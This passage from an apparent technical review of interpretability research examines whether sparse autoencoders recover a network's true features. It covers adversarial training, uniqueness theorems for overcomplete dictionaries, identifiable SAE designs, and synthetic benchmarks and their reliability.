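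All the evidence comes from toy networks like those of Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Elimadi trained them at four sparsity levels, with each feature absent between 78% and 90% of the time, and counted a feature as dropped if its vector was shorter than 0.01. At every level, the adversarially trained network dropped more features than the ordinary one. The experiment left out both ends of the sparsity range, where the difference was not expected to be clear because both networks drop most features when sparsity is lower and keep them all when it is much higher.

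Elimadi then scaled all directions to the same length and added up each feature's overlaps with the others, keeping their signs. The dropped features had higher totals on average. The remaining features' totals were closer to −1, the value for a feature that has one exact opposite and is perpendicular to the rest.

The high overlap totals could be a result of the network dropping the features, so they do not show that interference caused it to drop them. Elimadi measured the overlaps after training, when the directions of the dropped features had almost no length. Scaling these directions up makes their overlaps look important, although they hardly affect the network's output.

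In a second experiment, Elimadi multiplied the strengths of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels, so limited capacity cannot explain the difference.

The design of the data makes this result likely, though. The attacks were 10% as long as the average input, and nearly all of the input's length comes from the strong features. At the highest sparsity level, an attack can change the input by about 0.9, more than four times the maximum strength of a weak feature. An attack could therefore erase any weak feature or make an absent one seem present, so a network trained on such attacks gains little by representing weak features. The experiment shows that a network can reduce superposition by dropping features that attacks easily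 change, but it doesn't show that features in trained image or language models divide so clearly into strong and weak.

### Differences in task, capacity and measurement

Differences in task and capacity can explain much of the disagreement. The toy networks have limited capacity by design, with five times as many features as dimensions. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, probably has less spare capacity than one trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten. If the two regimes are real, adversarial training should reduce the number of features in both cases, as Gorton and Lewis found. The increases that Bereska and colleagues found came mostly from easy tasks and wide layers.

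The measures also differ, so adversarial training could lower the reconstruction error and raise the entropy-based feature count in the same layer. Reconstruction error with a fixed number of active latents depends on how many features each input needs, while the entropy-based count depends on how evenly activity is spread across features over all inputs. If every input activates just one of 1,000 equally common features, the effective number of features is 1,000, but an autoencoder with eight active latents could reconstruct every input. If the same 20 perpendicular features are active on every input, the effective number may be only 20, but eight latents would leave a large error.

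Shi and colleagues add that Bereska and colleagues' count is a different quantity from the capacities defined for toy models. The choice of inputs may also matter, because Bereska and colleagues combined measurements on ordinary and adversarial inputs to estimate the effect of adversarial training. If attacks activate additional latents, as Gorton and Lewis found, part of an apparent increase could come from the inputs rather than the network.

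Measuring the same networks both ways while varying the task and width would help separate these explanations. A later experiment does part of this with a language model. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training GPT-2 Small on a billion tokens of text, with and without attacks on the vectors that represent the words. The autoencoder's error was 2.65% lower for the model trained with attacks. On a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence, that model activated 1,196 latents, 26% fewer than the ordinary model's 1,612. Both models chose correctly more than 99% of the time.

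Elimadi also looked for the smallest set of connections that could reproduce this behavior. Both models needed about 1,000 connections to reach 85% of full performance, but to reach 95%, the robust model needed about 2,000 and the ordinary one about 16,000. This suggests that adversarial training can make a computation easier to trace, although it doesn't show that less superposition is the reason.

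To check the result without an autoencoder, Elimadi measured how quickly the variance of the activations drops from one principal direction to the next. It dropped faster in more robust models, which Elimadi interprets as a simpler representation. But the faster drop could just mean that the activations use fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct but would not reduce the overlap between features. In the image classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues trained with weight decay, using fewer dimensions was associated with stronger interference effects.

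## When an overcomplete decomposition is unique

Counting active latents, as Elimadi did to compare robust and ordinary models, is only informative if an activation vector determines which latents should be active. An overcomplete dictionary does not settle this on its own. Three claims about uniqueness are easy to confuse:

- The code is unique. For a known dictionary, only one sparse list of strengths rebuilds a given activation vector.
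- The dictionary is unique. Only one set of directions, apart from order and scale, gives sparse codes for a whole collection of activation vectors.
- The dictionary matches the network. Its directions are the ones that later layers use.

Theorems can establish that a code or a dictionary is unique, given assumptions about the data, but showing that a dictionary matches the network requires empirical evidence.

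### The null space

With the three vectors at 120 degrees, adding the same number t to all three coefficients leaves a point unchanged. Take x = 3·f1 + f2, which has the coefficients (3, 1, 0). Choosing t to cancel one coefficient at a time gives all the descriptions with two terms:

- (3, 1, 0)
- (2, 0, −1)
- (0, −2, −3)

Almost every point in the plane has three such descriptions. The exceptions are points along one of the vectors, and these points need only one term.

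Of the two-term descriptions, only (3, 1, 0) has no negative coefficients. For any combination of these three vectors, subtracting the smallest coefficient from all three is the only way to reach a zero without making anything negative, so requiring non-negative coefficients makes the two-term description unique. This requirement also changes which description an L1 penalty selects. Among non-negative descriptions, (3, 1, 0) has the smallest total, 4. If negative coefficients are allowed, the penalty sums absolute values and selects (2, 0, −1), with a total of 3.

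Requiring non-negative coefficients is not enough to make decompositions unique for larger dictionaries. In the pentagon of feature directions that toy networks learn, a point between two neighboring directions can be written as a non-negative combination of two directions in three ways. One uses both neighbors, and each of the others replaces one neighbor with the next direction beyond it.

The directions in any dictionary can be written as the columns of a d × M matrix D. If two codes a and a′ rebuild the same vector, then D·(a − a′) = 0, so their difference lies in the null space of D. When the directions span activation space, the null space has M − d dimensions. This is 1 for the three vectors, whose null space is a line, and 3,584 for 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions.

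### When sparsity leaves only one code

Sparsity can restore uniqueness if every nonzero vector in the null space of D has many nonzero entries. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, explain this with the spark, the smallest number of columns of D that are linearly dependent. A code with fewer than spark/2 nonzero entries is the unique sparsest code for its vector. This is because the difference between two different codes for the same vector lies in the null space, so it has at least as many nonzero entries as the spark. If one code has fewer than spark/2 nonzero entries, the other must have more than spark/2.

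The three vectors have a spark of 3, so only codes with one active entry are guaranteed to be unique. For directions chosen at random in d dimensions, the spark is d + 1 with probability 1. With 512 dimensions, every code with up to 256 active entries is therefore unique, no matter how large the dictionary is.

This guarantee is fragile because it only rules out two codes producing exactly the same vector. Two codes with 256 active entries each can together involve 512 directions, and some combination of 512 random directions in 512 dimensions comes very close to zero. Two quite different codes could then produce almost the same vector, and a little noise would make them indistinguishable. For a dictionary that is not random, computing the spark can also require checking an enormous number of subsets of its directions.

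Coherence, the largest absolute overlap μ between any two directions, gives a test that is easy to compute. Suppose p unit vectors are linearly dependent, and let c be the largest coefficient, in absolute value, in a combination that sums to zero. Taking the inner product with the vector that has this coefficient shows that the other p − 1 terms must cancel c, and each can contribute at most μ·|c|. Therefore p must be at least 1 + 1/μ, and a code is unique if

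k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

This is the same limit as in the stability theorem of Donoho and colleagues. When a code satisfies it and there is no noise, minimizing the L1 penalty also recovers that code exactly. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices*, note that the limit is sharp, meaning that uniqueness can fail as soon as k reaches it. For example, four unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular tetrahedron have pairwise overlaps of −1/3, so the limit is 2. The vectors sum to zero, so v1 + v2 equals −v3 − v4, and this point has two different codes with two active entries each.

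Cai and Jiang also show that the coherence of M random directions in d dimensions approaches 2·√(ln M/d) as M and d grow. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, this formula gives 0.255, slightly above the typical value at this size. The table shows the largest number of active entries for which each test guarantees a unique code.

| Test, for M = 4,096 and d = 512 | Largest k |
|---|---|
| Coherence, random directions | 2 |
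| Coherence, at the Welch bound | 12 |
| Spark, random directions, no noise | 256 |

Because of the Welch bound, the coherence test cannot guarantee uniqueness for more than 12 active entries at this size, and SAEs often use more.

### Restricted isometry

A stronger approach looks at whole groups of directions instead of pairs. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, define the restricted isometry constant δ of a dictionary, for groups of size n, as the smallest number for which

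(1 − δ)·‖c‖² ≤ ‖D·c‖² ≤ (1 + δ)·‖c‖²

holds for every code c with at most n active entries. If δ is near zero, any n directions behave almost as if they were perpendicular, even though the whole dictionary is highly redundant.

If δ is below 1 for groups of size 2k, no two different codes with k active entries produce the same vector. The difference between two such codes has at most 2k active entries, so by the lower bound it produces a zero vector only if the codes are identical. Unlike the spark, the constant also gives a margin against noise, because codes a distance r apart produce vectors at least r·√(1 − δ) apart.

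Proving that a particular dictionary has this property is hard, because the number of groups is enormous. Candes and Tao instead prove that random dictionaries very probably satisfy a stricter version, under which L1 minimization finds the code. When there are twice as many directions as dimensions, their proof covers codes in which up to 0.023% of the entries are active, which is less than one entry for a dictionary of 4,096 directions. In their experiments, recovery worked up to about 17%, or about 700 entries for a dictionary of that size. They describe their numerical bounds as overly pessimistic.

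### Typical combinations of features

Experiments do much better than worst-case guarantees partly because most codes don't include an unusually close pair of directions. A dictionary of 4,096 directions contains about 8.4 million pairs, but a code with ten active entries contains 45 of them. If the entries are chosen at random, the chance of including any of the thousand closest pairs is about 0.5%.

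*Random Subdictionaries and Coherence Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery* (2013) uses a weaker isometry condition that must hold only for most sparse codes. This condition alone does not guarantee recovery, because an inactive direction could still resemble a combination of active ones. The paper therefore adds a condition on the overlap between a random active set and a direction outside it, and shows that the two together allow stable recovery.

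The Welch bound limits the coherence test to roughly √d active entries, a limit known as the square-root bottleneck. *Where is Randomness Needed to Break the Square-Root Bottleneck?* (2010) shows that the limit rises to the order of d/log M when the active entries are in random positions. Without constant factors, the two limits are about 23 and 62 for the dictionary of 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions. Some of the active entries can be in arbitrary positions, provided those entries belong to a large part of the dictionary with much lower coherence than the whole.

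In real text, however, related features tend to occur together rather than at random. A passage about dogs is more likely than average to mention leashes or veterinarians. If related features also have similar directions, the combinations that are hardest to decode may be common.

### When the data determine the dictionary

An SAE has to learn both its dictionary and the codes. The data never determine the order of the dictionary entries or the scale of each direction. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, ask when the data determine everything else.

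Uniqueness is simple to show when each data point uses only one dictionary entry (k = 1). Suppose each point lies along one of M directions, no two of which are parallel, and the data include at least one point from each direction. If another dictionary of M entries also describes every point with one active entry, each point must lie along one of its entries. Points from different original directions cannot share an entry because they are not parallel, so the new dictionary must contain the original directions.

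If k is larger, a single point no longer determines a direction, but many points with the same active set determine the subspace that its directions span. Intersecting these subspaces then isolates the individual directions. For example, if some points combine v1 and v2 and others combine v1 and v3, each group spans a plane, and the two planes meet in the line along v1.

An overcomplete decomposition is unique only if no two codes with k active entries produce the same vector under the true dictionary. The three vectors at 120 degrees fail this requirement when two features are active at a time. The data can then fill the whole plane, and any three directions can describe every point with two signed terms, as long as no two of the directions are parallel.

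The data must also contain enough points from each active set. Hillar and Sommer prove that k + 1 random points from every possible set of k active features are enough, with probability 1. With 4,096 features and two active at a time, that is about 25 million points. With ten active at a time, it is about 4 × 10³⁰, far more than the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments succeed with less data.

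Under the theorem's conditions, any method that reconstructs all the data with sufficiently sparse codes must have found the true dictionary. The theorem does not guarantee that a training method will find such a reconstruction.

Hillar and Sommer also describe an experiment that resembles superposition. They used a random matrix to compress image patches of 16 × 16 pixels to half as many numbers, then trained a sparse coding method to learn a dictionary for the compressed data. The dictionary looked like random patterns, but correlating its codes with the original patches recovered the oriented edges that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. A latent can therefore represent a meaningful feature even if its direction looks meaningless, which is one reason to interpret latents by the inputs that activate them.

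### Features that always occur together

A decomposition can be unique even if the data don't contain every combination of active features. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that a much smaller collection of combinations can be enough if, for every feature, the combinations that contain it have no other feature in common.

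For instance, nine features could be arranged in a 3 × 3 grid, with the active features always forming a complete row or column. Only six active sets occur, but each feature is the only one in both its row and its column. If the nine directions lie in six dimensions with no unusual dependencies, the data can determine all nine. The overcompleteness ratio is 1.5, the same as for the three vectors in the plane.

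Two features that always occur together break this rule, because no active set contains one without the other. The data then determine only the plane spanned by their directions, as Zhao's warning about such pairs implies. Requiring nonnegative strengths narrows the choice to pairs of directions that enclose all the data, but several pairs may still qualify. If the two features' strengths are always proportional, the data lie along a single line, and one latent can replace both.

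Garfinkle and Hillar also show that if the noise in the data is small enough, the errors in the recovered directions are at most proportional to the noise.

They consider the case in which the learned dictionary is too large, which matters for SAEs because nobody knows the true number of features. In the grid example, given enough data, a dictionary with ten entries is guaranteed to contain at least eight of the nine true directions. The guarantee weakens if the data include more active sets per feature. When each feature belongs to ten active sets, each surplus entry can leave up to nine true directions missing from the dictionary, and a dictionary about 11% too large has no guarantee. This is a limit of the theorem, and a particular oversized dictionary may still contain the true directions.

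### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, apply this theory to SAEs. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent training runs, each with unlimited data, would give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from the order and signs of the entries. This definition is practical because researchers can compare two runs without knowing the network's true features.

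The definition mentions codes separately because two encoders can share a dictionary but use different latents to produce exactly the same reconstruction. Nelson and colleagues prove this by constructing a dictionary with two interchangeable pairs of directions in the same plane. For example, one pair could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894). The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first pair and also 0.745 times the sum of the second.

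The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that SAEs learn them. Its construction places all the directions in a subspace of only k dimensions, which would be a very strange result for an SAE trained on a language model's activations.

To rule out interchangeable codes, Nelson and colleagues relax the restricted isometry property. They require the isometry inequality to hold for the union of the active sets of two random inputs. This condition is much weaker than one on all possible groups because it covers only the combinations that the data produce.

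They estimate how well a dictionary satisfies it by measuring how far the directions in such a set are from perpendicular. For unit vectors, the measure is the sum of the squared overlaps between different directions, divided by the number of directions. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, this value should be about 79/768, or 0.103. A standard SAE trained on activations from the small language model Pythia-160M scored 0.183, so directions that were active on similar inputs overlapped more than random ones would.

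Their main theorem guarantees that two SAEs nearly agree on both the dictionary and the codes if several conditions hold:

- Both SAEs satisfy the relaxed isometry condition.
- For every entry, the data contain two active sets that share only that entry, and no two entries always occur together.
- The strengths within each active set vary enough to fill all k dimensions.
- Reconstruction error is very small on every input.

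The proof matches the subspaces of the two SAEs, then intersects them to match individual directions, much like the proof of Hillar and Sommer's theorem. After a conference accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues formalized the main argument in the proof checker Lean, with help from GPT-6 Astra, and found that their original condition on varied strengths was too weak. The proof needs a varied group of inputs that share an active set in both SAEs, but the original condition guaranteed such a group for only one of them. They strengthened the condition and repaired the proof.

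SAEs have much larger reconstruction errors than the theorem allows. With k = 40, the theorem requires an error below about 0.7% of an input's length, even if all the active directions are perpendicular. The squared errors on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.148 to 0.179 for inputs of length 1, so the error was about 40% of the input's length. The theorem explains what could make SAEs agree, but it does not guarantee that the SAEs in the experiments would.

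### Changes to the autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues name three obstacles to identifiability in standard SAEs, and they change the design to address each one.

1. Latents can usually have only positive activations, so a dictionary may need both a direction and its opposite. This wastes entries and pushes the coherence toward 1. The new design uses AbsTopK, an existing variant of TopK that keeps the k numbers with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative.
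2. Training does not ensure that directions active together are distinct enough. The modified SAE, called iSAE, adds a penalty based on the measure of overlap.
3. The encoder makes a single, nearly linear pass, which may not be enough to find the right code. A further version, iSAE-ME, runs five steps, each of which corrects the previous code before keeping the k largest entries.

Allowing negative activations can also, in principle, make a decomposition non-unique. With the three vectors at 120 degrees, the two-term code was unique because activations could not be negative.

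They trained several SAEs of each design with different random seeds, using dictionaries of 4,096 entries in 768 dimensions and k = 40. They then matched the entries of each pair of dictionaries and measured the average cosine similarity between matched entries. To compare codes, they divided the number of latents active in both SAEs by the number active in at least one. A value of 1 means the active sets are identical.

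| | Synthetic data, dictionary similarity | Synthetic data, active-set agreement | Pythia-160M, dictionary similarity | Pythia-160M, active-set agreement | DINOv2, active-set agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

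In the table, the synthetic data are sums of 40 random directions from a dictionary of 4,096, and DINOv2 is a vision model. The AbsTopK results show that a stable dictionary can have unstable codes in practice. Its dictionaries had a similarity of 0.935, but agreement between the active sets was only 0.487. When Nelson and colleagues ran orthogonal matching pursuit on the same dictionaries, agreement rose to 0.914. The dictionaries could therefore give consistent codes, but the one-pass encoder did not find them.

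With the multistep encoder, both the dictionaries and the codes agreed almost perfectly. The coherence test would guarantee unique codes for only two or three active entries in a random dictionary of this size, so typical inputs were clearly much easier than the worst case. When the true directions were clustered, the active-set agreement of iSAE-ME fell to 0.873.

The comparison with TopK on synthetic data is less informative because part of AbsTopK's improvement comes from how the data were generated. Feature strengths were positive or negative with equal probability, so a TopK SAE would have needed 8,192 entries to represent both signs of every feature, but it had only 4,096.

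On the language model, AbsTopK alone gave the largest gain, raising agreement between active sets from 0.398 to 0.631, or from about 23 shared latents out of 40 to about 31. Adding the overlap penalty lowered measured overlap from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the value for random directions. The penalty raised agreement for the matching pursuit codes from 0.398 to 0.472 but lowered it for the SAE's own codes. On DINOv2, the penalty raised agreement for both.

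The multistep encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on both real models, but its features agreed least between runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, but also say the dictionaries may be too small for the data. The experiments covered one layer of one language model and one vision model, and used only SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents, so other designs could behave differently.

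Greater agreement did not make the latents clearly more useful either. On a test of how well a few latents can detect known concepts in Pythia-160M, all four designs scored between 0.906 and 0.909. On a test of removing unwanted correlations by switching latents off, standard TopK did best, scoring 0.381 to AbsTopK's 0.330. Nelson and colleagues note that this test may favor TopK, because a latent that can be negative does not simply indicate whether a concept is present.

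### Agreement with the network

Nelson and colleagues treat agreement between runs as a minimum requirement for interpreting a network. They argue that if two SAEs imply different mechanisms, at least one must be wrong. But SAEs can agree and still be wrong. For example, if two of the network's features always occur together in the training data, every run may combine them into one latent.

The uniqueness theorems all assume that activation vectors are sparse sums of a fixed set of directions. They describe the structure of the activation data without using any information about what later layers do with it. Suppose a layer represents cats and dogs along perpendicular directions, cats and dogs seldom appear in the same text, and every later layer responds only to the sum of the two strengths. The data can determine separate directions for cats and dogs, even though the rest of the network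 uses only a single feature for pets.

Conversely, later layers might read two features separately even though the features always occur together in the available data. No method that uses only sparse structure in the activation vectors from that data could separate them. An experimenter could tell them apart by moving the activation vector in different directions within the plane the two features span and measuring how the network's output changes.

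## Whether sparse autoencoders recover features that are known in advance

The uniqueness theorems give conditions under which sparse data determine a dictionary, but there is no list of a language model's true features to check a learned dictionary against. Researchers can instead test SAEs on synthetic data. They choose the feature directions, decide which features are active in each sample, and add up the active directions. Then they train an SAE on the sums and compare the learned dictionary with the directions they chose.

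Such experiments test the common assumption that if an SAE reconstructs activation vectors well from a few latents, it has probably found the right latents. The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, the fraction of the variation in the data that the reconstruction reproduces.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per sample. Every sparse autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its size and sparsity matched the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

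The comparison covered TopK, JumpReLU and two newer designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of samples, so the number of active latents can vary from sample to sample. A Matryoshka SAE also trains the first part of its dictionary to reconstruct the data by itself, which encourages the SAE to put general features there.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found only 3. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to recover them. In a more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%.

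Those low percentages partly reflect how rare most of the features were. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. In this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE could therefore miss most of the features and still have latents for many of those active in a typical sample. But rarity can't explain the failures with equally common features.

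A dictionary of 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space can reconstruct vectors well even if its directions are unrelated to the features, because it has so many to choose from. Suppose the directions are random. The one best aligned with a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, and subtracting its contribution removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. By a rough estimate, 20 such steps would explain 80–90% of the variance. Explaining 71% of the variance in this setting is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found any of the features.

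### Correlated and hierarchical features

Features in real text are not independent, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger set of synthetic data that takes this into account. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time, and it includes three complications:

- Correlation: for each sample, the generator draws one random number per feature, with correlations between them, and activates the features whose numbers exceed a threshold.
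- Hierarchy: 10,880 of the features form 128 trees, like "golden retriever" under "dog" under "animal". A feature can be active only if its parent is, at most one child of each parent is active, and a child's strength rises with its parent's.
- Superposition: the directions are random vectors that an optimization step pushes slightly apart. On average, a feature's largest overlap with any other feature is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model with roughly 2,000 dimensions.

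They recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer latents than the model has features. To score an SAE, they match latents to true features and average the cosine similarities of the matched pairs. They also calculate an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect latent and combines how often a feature is present when its latent is active with how often the latent is active when the feature is present.

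Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1 of any SAE design, at about 0.88. Logistic regression classifiers, trained with the correct labels on the 4,096 most common features, reached 0.974. Each classifier computes one weighted sum of the activation vector, much as an SAE's encoder does for each latent, so a simple encoder could detect the features almost perfectly. The difficulty is in learning the right weights without labels.

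Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite relatively poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best, but their latents scored poorly. These SAEs have no separate encoder and choose latents one at a time, as orthogonal matching pursuit does, but without refitting the strengths of the latents already chosen.

To find out why Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data better, but their latents matched the true features less well. All the other designs reconstructed the data less well as overlap increased. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit's step-by-step search exploits accidental overlaps between directions.

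The estimate for random dictionaries supports this explanation. With 4,096 unrelated directions, 25 steps would explain more than half of a vector's squared length in 256 dimensions, but roughly 30% in 768 dimensions. In a more crowded space, a good search can achieve more with a bad dictionary, and there is less pressure on training to improve the dictionary.

### Two hundred fits without a full recovery

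*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports part of an experiment that Lionel Levine had specified in a research agenda on superposition. The experiment tests when an SAE recovers two features separately and when it merges them, if one feature never occurs without the other. Theory predicts merging in the simple case of two such features and the best possible codes, where the best dictionary has one latent for the more common feature and one for the sum of both.

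The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with at most eight active on average. In some settings, up to half of the features could be active only when a particular partner was. The sparse autoencoders used the original design, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. Full recovery meant that every feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A merge was a latent nearly equal to a weighted sum of two features.

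Plascencia trained 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs), 20 in each of ten settings, and found no case of full recovery or merging. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but only 0.42% of the features had a matching latent. Depending on the setting, the median feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7. Random directions would reach about 0.35, so the SAEs had learned something about the features.

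Longer training made almost no difference. Training on small random batches, the usual practice, gave a similar result 64 times faster, so Plascencia used this method to train another 3,300 SAEs over the full range of settings. None merged any features, and none recovered all 256, though a third of them had only 128 latents and so could not have recovered them all.

The near-perfect reconstruction is less surprising because the codes were not sparse. They were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true codes. In every setting, the average sample activated at least 75 latents, counting even tiny activations, and 64 suitable directions are enough to reconstruct any vector in 64 dimensions exactly.

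The penalty may have been too weak. The largest value of λ was 0.01, which on its own would lower a latent's activation by 0.01, while the true strengths were between 1 and 2. Reconstruction errors therefore added far more to the loss than extra active latents did. But the codes were densest at the largest penalties, so a stronger penalty might not have been enough.

Plascencia's experiment shows that a theorem about the best possible dictionary may not describe the dictionaries that training produces, though Plascencia does not conclude that recovery is impossible.

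### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

With a real language model, researchers cannot compare latents with true features, so they use indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether SAEs could do well on these tests even if part of each SAE was random. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, and compared them with three restricted versions:

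- Frozen decoder: the dictionary directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine what each latent responds to keep their random starting values. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

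The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, where guessing would give 0.5. Fact editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

| | Explained variance | Concept detection | Fact editing |
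|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a further test, one language model described what a latent responds to, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. Latents from the fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and those from the soft-frozen version scored 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

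The restricted versions match fully trained SAEs, as Korznikov and colleagues claim, only if the best version is chosen separately for each test. In all 30 comparisons, on three layers of two language models, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance. They were also significantly better at concept detection in 21 comparisons and at fact editing in 20. With only three training runs per version, the remaining comparisons do not show that the versions were equal.

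The restrictions also allow more learning than the word "frozen" suggests. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still turn far enough to reach 0.6 with the feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That may be enough for an edit to work, although Korznikov and colleagues are right that such a direction would almost never reach 0.8 with a chosen feature.

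### How reliable the standard tests are

A frozen decoder has little effect on concept detection because the test never uses the decoder. Chanin (2026) demonstrated this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by shuffling the decoder of a trained SAE, so that each latent was active on the same inputs as before but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. Scores did not change on two versions of concept detection or on the test with written descriptions, which also doesn't use the decoder. On the fact-editing test, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

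Tests that use only the encoder can still distinguish a trained encoder from a random one. When Chanin replaced all the weights with random values, concept detection with five latents fell from 0.88 to 0.75. That is still well above chance, because among thousands of random latents a few will correlate with almost any concept.

Chanin also checked whether the tests in SAEBench, the most widely used collection, give higher scores to better SAEs. Two of them failed:

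- Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents most important for recognizing one class, such as a profession, and checks whether recognition of that class suffers more than recognition of the others.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on data in which two attributes always occur together, such as profession and gender. It switches off the latents for the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears.

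Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and compared their scores on two tests with how well their latents matched the true features. Scores on targeted probe perturbation, at its standard setting, had essentially no correlation with this match (−0.03). Spurious correlation removal gave 11 of the 35 SAEs a higher score than a perfect SAE built from the true features. When the tests switched off 500 latents, scores on both also fell as SAEs for Gemma-2-2B were trained for longer. Nelson and colleagues used a test of this kind to measure the removal of unwanted correlations, so TopK's lead over AbsTopK on that test is weak evidence that TopK's latents were better.

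The most reliable test was a version of concept detection that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Repeated runs on the same SAE gave almost identical scores, but the test still did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. Concept detection scores can also approach their maximum while the latents still match the features imperfectly. On the synthetic data, nearly all the trained SAEs detected individual features with more than 99% accuracy when the classifier could use 16 latents, although the average cosine similarity between latents and features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

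### When recovery succeeds

Some SAEs recover known features. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated data in 768 dimensions with an average of 60 active features, and varied the total number of features and how much their frequencies differed. The table shows the average cosine similarity between matched latents and features when all features were equally frequent. Unrelated random directions would score about 0.14.

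| Features | Features per dimension | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 12 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 16 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

At four features per dimension, Choi and colleagues' ReLU SAE found nearly all the feature directions. Plascencia's data had the same ratio, so neither the ratio nor the basic SAE design can fully explain the failures there. However, the codes in the two studies were very different. Choi and colleagues' SAE activated about 67 of its 3,072 latents, close to the true average of 60 active features.

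TopK did badly at 12 or more features per dimension, although it recovered 99.9% of the features at 32 per dimension in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues. A design that works well on one synthetic dataset can therefore fail on another.

Choi and colleagues also tested their own method, ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with a separate search for each sample's sparse code under an L1 penalty. It then recalculates the strengths of the chosen latents without the penalty, because the penalty shrinks them. During training, ConSDL also penalizes pairs of latents that are active together and have very similar directions. It recovered almost all the directions and strengths in all 16 combinations of feature number and frequency, which shows that the data were sufficient to determine the features that the other methods failed to find.

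This success seems to conflict with the poor results of Matching Pursuit SAEs, which also search step by step. The difference may come from the data, since Choi and colleagues' features were active independently of one another, while SynthSAEBench has hierarchical features and four times as many features as latents. If a dictionary has no latent for an active feature, a thorough search will fit that feature's contribution with other latents that overlap with it.

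Better training can also raise the SynthSAEBench scores. In *Letting Claude Do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin describes a loop in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed, programmed and tested changes, with occasional suggestions. The F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.97, matching logistic regression. The average cosine similarity rose from 0.78 to 0.84, close to the 0.87 that Chanin got by training a decoder of the same size on the true feature strengths.

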